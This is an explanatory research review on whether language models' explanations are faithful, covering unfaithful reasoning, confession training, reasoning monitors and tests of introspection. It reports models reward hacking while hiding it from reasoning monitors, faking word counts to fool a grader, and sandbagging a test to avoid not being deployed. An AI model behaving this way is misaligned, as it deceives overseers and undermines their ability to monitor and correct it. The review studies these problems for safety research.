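The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's explanations were unfaithful. The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present and the explanation didn't acknowledge the cue.

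| Task and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward model | With disclaimers, broad rule | With disclaimers, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 8B | 24.8% | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Algebra, 27B | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| Pronouns, 8B | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Pronouns, 27B | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

These figures come from the model's single most likely response at each step. The researchers also sampled 16 responses per question and took the majority answer. With this method, ordinary preference training with the 27B reward model raised the unfaithful share on pronouns from 14.1% to 25.0%, and training with the broad rule lowered it to 7.5%. Across both methods, disclaimers gave a lower unfaithful share than the ordinary reward model in 14 of 16 comparisons.

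The harm from ordinary preference training was less consistent. With the 8B reward model, the unfaithful share on pronouns fell slightly in the table and from 14.1% to 9.8% in the majority test. On algebra, the disclaimers helped only a little and did not make the model much more open about using the solutions, which it acknowledged in about 3% to 5% of responses whichever grader it was trained with. This fits the reward table, where a causal test lowers the reward for the shortcut but does not reward admitting it.

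Some explanations may have been counted as unfaithful because the model's answers were unstable, rather than because it hid its reliance on the cue. Before training, the model answered at least 24.8% of algebra problems correctly only when given the solution. But having the solution raised accuracy by just 18.1 points, so the model must have answered at least 6.7% correctly only without it. Copying the solution is unlikely to explain those cases, and similar instability probably explains some of the changes in the other direction. The language model that detected acknowledgements also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 95% of a sample of algebra responses but only 79% of pronoun responses.

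Adding the disclaimer to every response did little to reduce the advantage from the cue, so the causal information mattered and the wording alone can't explain the improvement. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave 300 questions about software to the models trained on algebra. The narrow rule reduced reliance on the supplied solutions in 3 of 4 comparisons, and acknowledgements stayed about the same.

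The method needs a good counterfactual input for each question, and the developer has to know which cue to remove. Overlapping cues are also a problem. If the applicant's branch reveals the district, blanking out the postcode may not change the decision, and the reward model then gets no evidence that the district influenced it.

### An accidental penalty at Google

In Ferreira's experiments, the reward models penalized admissions as a side effect of their general training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a more direct case, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning.

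Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

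The 61% drop is in how often the terms appeared, not in how many hacks the model mentioned. The share of hacks it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring training by searching the reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

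In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other run, though it is only one comparison between small runs. The accident also shows that the reward can shape explanations even when the developer did not intend to train on them, simply because the grader receives the reasoning along with the answer.

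### Rewarding the answer and the report separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that resembles the last column of the reward table. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts the model to write a second text, called a confession, which lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession on how completely it lists the instructions and goals, how accurately it assesses the answer, and how well it covers the uncertainties.

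This score never affects the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a programming test and admits it, the model keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and also receives a reward for the confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the counts look right, then admitted in its confession that the letter did not meet the requirement.

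The confession's grader can't be certain whether the answer broke an instruction, so a model might learn to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth should usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes its tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward. If the model then denies that it cheated, it might also fool the confession's grader 50% of the time. But if it admits to cheating, it can point to the exact lines that trick the tests. If the grader accepts this admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

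An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this argument. OpenAI used the same weak model to score answers and confessions on tasks with sentence-length requirements like those in the letter. The model being trained learned to fool the grader with false word counts, so the grader became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The task favoured confessions, because checking the length of a sentence already identified as wrong is much easier than finding the error unaided. A false reason for a loan decision may be harder to check.

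Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This figure covers all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it does not give the share of violations that went unconfessed. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

OpenAI attributes almost all of these misses to genuine confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. The confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought. The company describes the experiments as a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data.

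### What a confession leaves out

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model rarely reported misbehaviour even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed to meet a specific objective because of the misbehaviour, instead of only expressing doubt about whether the misbehaviour had happened.

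The results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid exceeding the threshold. The researchers consider these cases borderline, but they are more serious failures as explanations because the model reported what it did without saying why.

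The same limit appeared when the researchers gave confessions to a monitor, a model that checks another model's behaviour. In some tests, the monitor had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions improved the results in others. Barak's team did not find this surprising, because confessions are meant to report wrongdoing, and being influenced by a hint is not necessarily wrong.

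A lender who told the model to ignore postcodes might therefore learn from a confession that the model had used them. Without that instruction, the model could truthfully report no violation, and a rejected applicant would still not know that the postcode caused the denial. Asking the model what caused each decision would help, but the confession's grader would then need a way to check the answer, such as rerunning the model with a different postcode.

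Training a model to write confessions may also affect its answers, because the same parameters produce both, even though the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training for honesty could in theory make such a model worse at its main task. It instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that is switched off while the model answers, so training the reporter cannot change the answers.

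Sharing parameters may also have a benefit. Barak and colleagues note that when the model confesses, it can draw on its earlier activations, including computation it never wrote down. To test whether this helps, they suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. They had not yet run this test, which resembles the earlier tests for privileged access.

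### Whether to train on reasoning at all

Confession training does not score the chain of thought. Barak and colleagues value reasoning partly because the only pressure on it is to help the model complete its task, so it may reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. A confession has a fixed structure and covers the questions asked. Google also avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues monitored a model's reasoning during training and found that the model produced reasoning that misled the monitor.

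Other researchers train on the reasoning deliberately. Counterfactual Simulation Training and the mutual-information reward of Anwar and colleagues both reward informative reasoning. Such rewards arguably push in a different direction from a penalty on unwanted content. If a grader penalises the word "postcode", a loan model can avoid the penalty by dropping the word while still using the postcode. If the reward instead depends on whether a simulator can predict the model's decision for another postcode, dropping the word lowers the reward.

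Turpin and colleagues' verbalisation fine-tuning gives this view some support. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025) reports that it reduced undetected reward hacking from 88% to 6%. Their training text described the unwanted behaviour openly, while Google's penalty discouraged such descriptions. Silent hacking fell with the fine-tuning and rose with the penalty. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward.

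Ferreira's team also warns that later training could undo this kind of improvement. A model that has learned to mention the postcode may stop if its next grader penalizes every mention.

Leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it will stay useful either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and that better pretraining improves its ability to solve problems without writing its reasoning down. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but conclude that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models improve. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any model available in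 October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

Both sides can accept that this evidence makes a strong case against penalising admissions. It is less clear whether rewarding accurate reasoning is safe, because it might also teach a model to control its reasoning more precisely, which could later help it leave things out. Researchers could test this by training three copies of the same model, one with a penalty on admissions, one with a reward for accurate reasoning and one with no pressure on its reasoning, then giving all three a new incentive to hide a shortcut.

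## Testing whether an explainer tracks causes or only outputs

Suppose a lender trains its loan model to answer questions about its own decisions, such as whether it would still have denied an application if the postcode had been different. On applications held out of training, the model answers 78% of the questions correctly. It may have learned to draw on the computation behind its decisions, or only to recognise the kinds of application in which the postcode usually matters. To find out which, the lender can test other predictors on the same questions. The figures in this table are invented.

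| Source of the answers | Correct | What a clear lead over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The loan model after explanation training | 78% | – |
| The loan model before explanation training | 60% | Training taught the model something about its decisions |
| A simple classifier trained on the same labels, given only the application text | 77% | The explainer uses more than patterns that link the text to the labels |
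| A different language model trained on the same labels | 78% | The loan model has information about itself that the labels don't teach |

Training raised the explainer's score by 18 points. But the simple classifier scores within a point of it, a gap that could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 questions, and the other language model does just as well. The lender's explainer is useful, but these results are not evidence that it has special access to its own processing. It might still be using internal information to reach answers that are also easy to get from the text, but nothing here suggests that it is.

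Two further tests are harder to pass. The lender could ask about a new kind of task, where learned patterns about postcodes would not help. It could also change how the model makes decisions and check whether the explanations change too.

### Held-out labels and the untrained model

Agreement with held-out labels is weak evidence that an explainer tracks causes, because the held-out questions usually share the patterns of the training questions. If the postcode matters in 80% of the test cases, an explainer that always says the postcode mattered scores 80%.

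The model's score before training is a better baseline, and it can be quite high. Mayne and colleagues had not trained any of their 18 models to explain themselves, yet every model's explanations helped simulators predict its behaviour. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, the changed question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which kept the changes realistic.

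With gains of 11% to 37%, as in that study, simulators that were right 70% of the time unaided would be right 73% to 81% of the time. So if a developer's trained explainer brought simulators to 80%, the training might have added nothing. This baseline varies by task, so the developer has to measure it on the same questions.

### Predicting the label from the input alone

A trained explainer can beat its untrained version by learning which inputs go with which labels. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh and colleagues, considers this possibility and sets two conditions for introspection in the strong sense of a model inspecting its own states. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce. They test this against the input rather than another model. The other condition, second-order computation, requires the model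 to represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing", and not merely use those states to produce an answer.

An explanation can be faithful without meeting either condition. The conditions matter when a developer wants to rely on a model's reports in cases nobody can check, because a pattern learned from the inputs may fail there.

Singh's team re-examined two earlier studies in which models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Ji-An's team found a direction in the activations that separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and labelled each sentence by its position along that direction. The model received some labelled examples in its prompt and predicted the labels of new sentences with accuracy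 well above chance.

The model could have predicted the labels by judging the ethics of each sentence, without access to its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgements before computing the direction. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

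In the other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strong its own belief in the true answer was, choosing from three levels. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Singh's team trained a simple classifier on the initial representations of just two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The team suspects that it relied on simple properties such as how common each name is.

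These experiments used models that learned from examples in the prompt, not models trained to explain themselves, but trained explainers can have the same weakness. Li and colleagues' patching explainers lost only about 4 points without the replacement activation. EVAL-X has a similar limit, because a selector can earn a high score using only a classifier's labels to choose words.

### An agent that looks for causes

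Planted cues are convenient for training because the developer knows in advance what might have influenced the answer. Real behaviour has many possible causes, most of which nobody has thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such causes automatically in four steps.

1. The target model responds 30 times to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
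2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the target model on each version and records how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation script containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused it. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, and adding a comment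 that explained what the inputs did still left the error in about 73% of responses.

CHIVE can also expose plausible but false reasoning. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses. Its chain of thought cited the show's popularity, but after the show was moved to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

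An investigation costs about $1 to $2. Its written conclusion may be partly wrong or leave out important causes, so the researchers take their test labels only from the experiments. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. The edits with no effect make good test cases because the investigator had picked them as worth trying.

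### Reading the transcript and reading the activations

The researchers first used these labels to test tools for reading activations. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

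Opus scored 0.814 on behaviours of Gemma-3-27B from the transcript alone. It scored 0.808 with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, 0.812 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 0.810 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The tools changed some of its estimates, but the improvements and new mistakes roughly cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder's descriptions.

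The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the 479 edits that mattered in one sample, Karvonen and colleagues found only three cases where the cause was explicitly stated. The tools in the test could only read the activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict.

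The researchers then made two kinds of training data from the investigations. In counterfactual prediction, the target model reads one of its own transcripts and answers yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. In open-ended explanation, it says why it behaved as it did. The reference explanation is a report of the whole investigation, including the causes, the experiments that support them and the hypotheses that failed.

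The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions in one version and 22,000 reports in the other, all from investigations by Opus. Any improvement could have come from copying a stronger model, so they also had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, investigate itself and trained it on the results.

On held-out investigations, counterfactual prediction training greatly improved both models and brought their AUROC to within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. Opus read only the transcripts and was not trained on either model's behaviour, so scoring this well does not require inside information. When the researchers restored the questions they had filtered out, many of them about behaviours with vague causes, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Familiarity with a model's habits may help more when the transcript contains few clues.

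### Training a second model on the same data

Opus had more general ability than Qwen3-8B but less information about Qwen's behaviour, so comparing them can't settle whether Qwen has privileged access. In 2024, Binder and colleagues introduced a more controlled comparison, in which they trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it may be using information that the training data does not contain.

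Each question was about a property of an answer, such as the second character of the next animal in a list, so the model could not simply give its usual answer. The models were trained on six datasets and tested on six others, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

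Each model had an advantage when predicting itself, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. More data did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The self-trained models also learned something about how likely each result was, although their training labels gave only the most likely one. For example, if a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, but the label gives only "a". On one such task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities was 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for the model trained to predict Llama, which fits with self-simulation.

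Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures, since a model can't easily work out a whole story before producing its first word. The trained models did no better than a simple guess when asked about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour also disappeared on the question most relevant to explanations. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. In the example they report, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Both were well above the 50% baseline.

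Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the CHIVE data, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 23,944 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

### An unresolved disagreement

This result conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who used the same pair of models and found a large self-advantage when Qwen predicted the effect of removing a hint. The difference in answer format does not explain the conflict. Their test required the explainer to name the new answer, while the CHIVE questions needed only a yes or no, but Qwen's trained copy still had an F1 of 87.0, compared with 70.5 for Llama, when scored only on whether the answer would change.

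Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the difference and offer two possibilities. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears with some models and tasks but not others. Alternatively, the CHIVE questions may be so varied that a model must first learn the target's general habits, which any model can do from the data, before it can use private information. In that case, an advantage might appear with more training.

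Output length may matter too. In Li's test, the answer without the hint was a single letter, which makes self-simulation easy. The behaviours in CHIVE occur in long, free-form responses, where self-simulation is much harder. This difference would reconcile the two studies, but it leaves the 2024 result on hints unexplained. Training the same pair of models on short and long answers, with equal amounts of data, would help separate these possibilities.

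Other studies also disagree. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent self-advantage, and in some tests a stronger Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama did. One pair, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, did show an advantage on one task. The paper concludes that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is the target. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than comparable models do.

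*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) found a much larger gap. It added a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same parameters as the ordinary assistant and answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. Its training covered ordinary behaviour, such as how a response would begin, and hidden instructions to adopt a persona. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on five tests for problems such as lying and reward hacking, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models trained on the same data.

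These two models were weak competitors, however. A more capable outside model, which only read the transcripts and was not trained on the data, scored 0.828. Against this model, the observer's lead fell from 0.22 to 0.08. When the models reasoned before giving a probability, the lead disappeared, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the outside model 0.822. The paper presents the results as evidence of privileged access but leaves open whether the observer reads internal states or has learned a good model of the assistant's behaviour.

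Even a clear lead over another model may have a simpler cause. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, which could make one better at predicting itself. Its experiments, as summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), showed that models predict each other better the more alike they are, with no extra advantage when a model predicts itself. A developer can check for this by including models closely related to the target in the comparison. Li's feature experiments did so, and the related models explained the features as well as the target's own copy did.

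*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than one an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In experiments, models reasoning about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, appeared to introspect by a looser definition but failed this one. The invented loan model also fails, because a classifier that needs little computation does almost as well.

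### Moving to a new kind of task

A model that has learned only the patterns of one task should do badly on another. Karvonen and colleagues gave the CHIVE-trained models two planted-hint tests that their training had not targeted. One used personal disputes from Reddit, each followed by the user's own verdict. The other used MMLU exam questions with the kinds of cue that Hase and Potts had tested, such as a professor's opinion.

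In every test case, the model's answer agreed with the hint. In half of them, the model would have given the same answer without the hint, so agreement alone didn't show whether the hint had mattered. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. A good explainer has a high rate when the hint changed its answer and a low rate when it didn't.

| Model | Disputes: swayed | Disputes: unswayed | Exams: swayed | Exams: unswayed |
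|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B's transcripts | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Both models improved, which is good evidence that they learned something more general than the patterns in their training data. Qwen3-8B did better than Opus on the disputes but still raised many false alarms on the exam questions. The larger model almost never raised a false alarm but missed 89% of the swayed verdicts. Its AUROC was better than expected from these rates, so a developer could catch more cases by treating a lower probability of "yes" as a warning.

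Opus had an advantage on the exam questions. Some hints pointed to the correct option, and answers that the hint had not swayed were more likely to be correct. A model that knew the subject could use this to guess whether the hint had mattered.

Open-ended explanation training transferred less well. The researchers asked each model why it gave its answer, and a judge checked whether the explanation named the hint as the cause. The 397B model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 Opus achieved when explaining the same transcripts. Most of this gain came from the disputes, where accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, while accuracy on the exam questions rose by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. After training, it cited the user's opinion as the cause of 84% of swayed verdicts and 82% of unswayed ones, so it had learned to mention the opinion without learning to tell when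 it had affected the verdict.

The researchers also gave the explanations to five simulators, which tried to predict the effects of edits in held-out investigations. The models' explanations did not help the simulators before the models were trained, but afterward they helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently predicted the effects of specific edits, and many of these predictions were wrong, so a strong simulator would have done better using the transcript alone. A developer who rewarded explanations for helping a weak simulator could therefore end up training the model to mislead more capable readers.

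Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' positive results. Their models classified short records with a few named features, so an explanation could cover most of what mattered. CHIVE uses long conversations and unusual mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues also found that when a behaviour had a single clear trigger, training made models more likely to name it. They treat this as preliminary because the same process generated both the training and test explanations.

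The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also transferred to tests of lying and reward hacking, which its training did not target. But those tests too required only a choice between two options, and the reward hacking test had just 40 cases. The paper did not measure the accuracy of the observer's free-form answers. The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest where a person has already named the possible cause or behaviour and the model only has to confirm it.

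### Changing the behaviour

If a lender retrains its loan model to ignore postcodes, without training it on any new explanations, the model should stop citing the postcode as a reason for its decisions. In her essay, Li proposes this as a requirement for introspective explanation. She also proposes the converse, that training a medical model to say it ignores users' suggestions should make it less influenced by them.

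In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o partly passed the first test. Guo and colleagues' regularised models passed it for hints and, less clearly, for refusals. These results are the best evidence so far that trained explanations can depend on current behaviour rather than on memorised facts, although self-simulation could account for both.

Explanation training can also make an explainer appear better than it is by changing the behaviour it explains. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with those of a control that uses only the average behaviour of other models. Training improved the models' predictions, but it also improved the control's, because it made the models' behaviour more typical. If training raises a model's accuracy about itself from 60% to 75% and the control's accuracy from 58% to 68%, only 5 of the 15 points gained are specific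 to the model.

Researchers can also intervene on the activations directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models in a prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their minds. In some trials, he changed the models' activations by adding a list of numbers that represented a concept. The models sometimes detected the injection, and rarely reported one when there was none. This test satisfies Singh's condition of privileged access because the input is the same with and without the injection.

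Singh and colleagues asked whether the models were detecting the injection itself or only that something was unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models this way, so they used open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but both also often reported an injection in the new trials. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

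The researchers had not trained these models for the task, and they expect training could teach a model to make the distinction. Even then, an accurate report would not show that the model represents its own states. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large could detect many injections without any self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network that a separate process represents facts about the computation producing the answer. Swapping internal values, as in interchange interventions, is one way to look for it. They consider this standard realistic because researchers can observe every step of a language model's computation, which they can't do with a person's.
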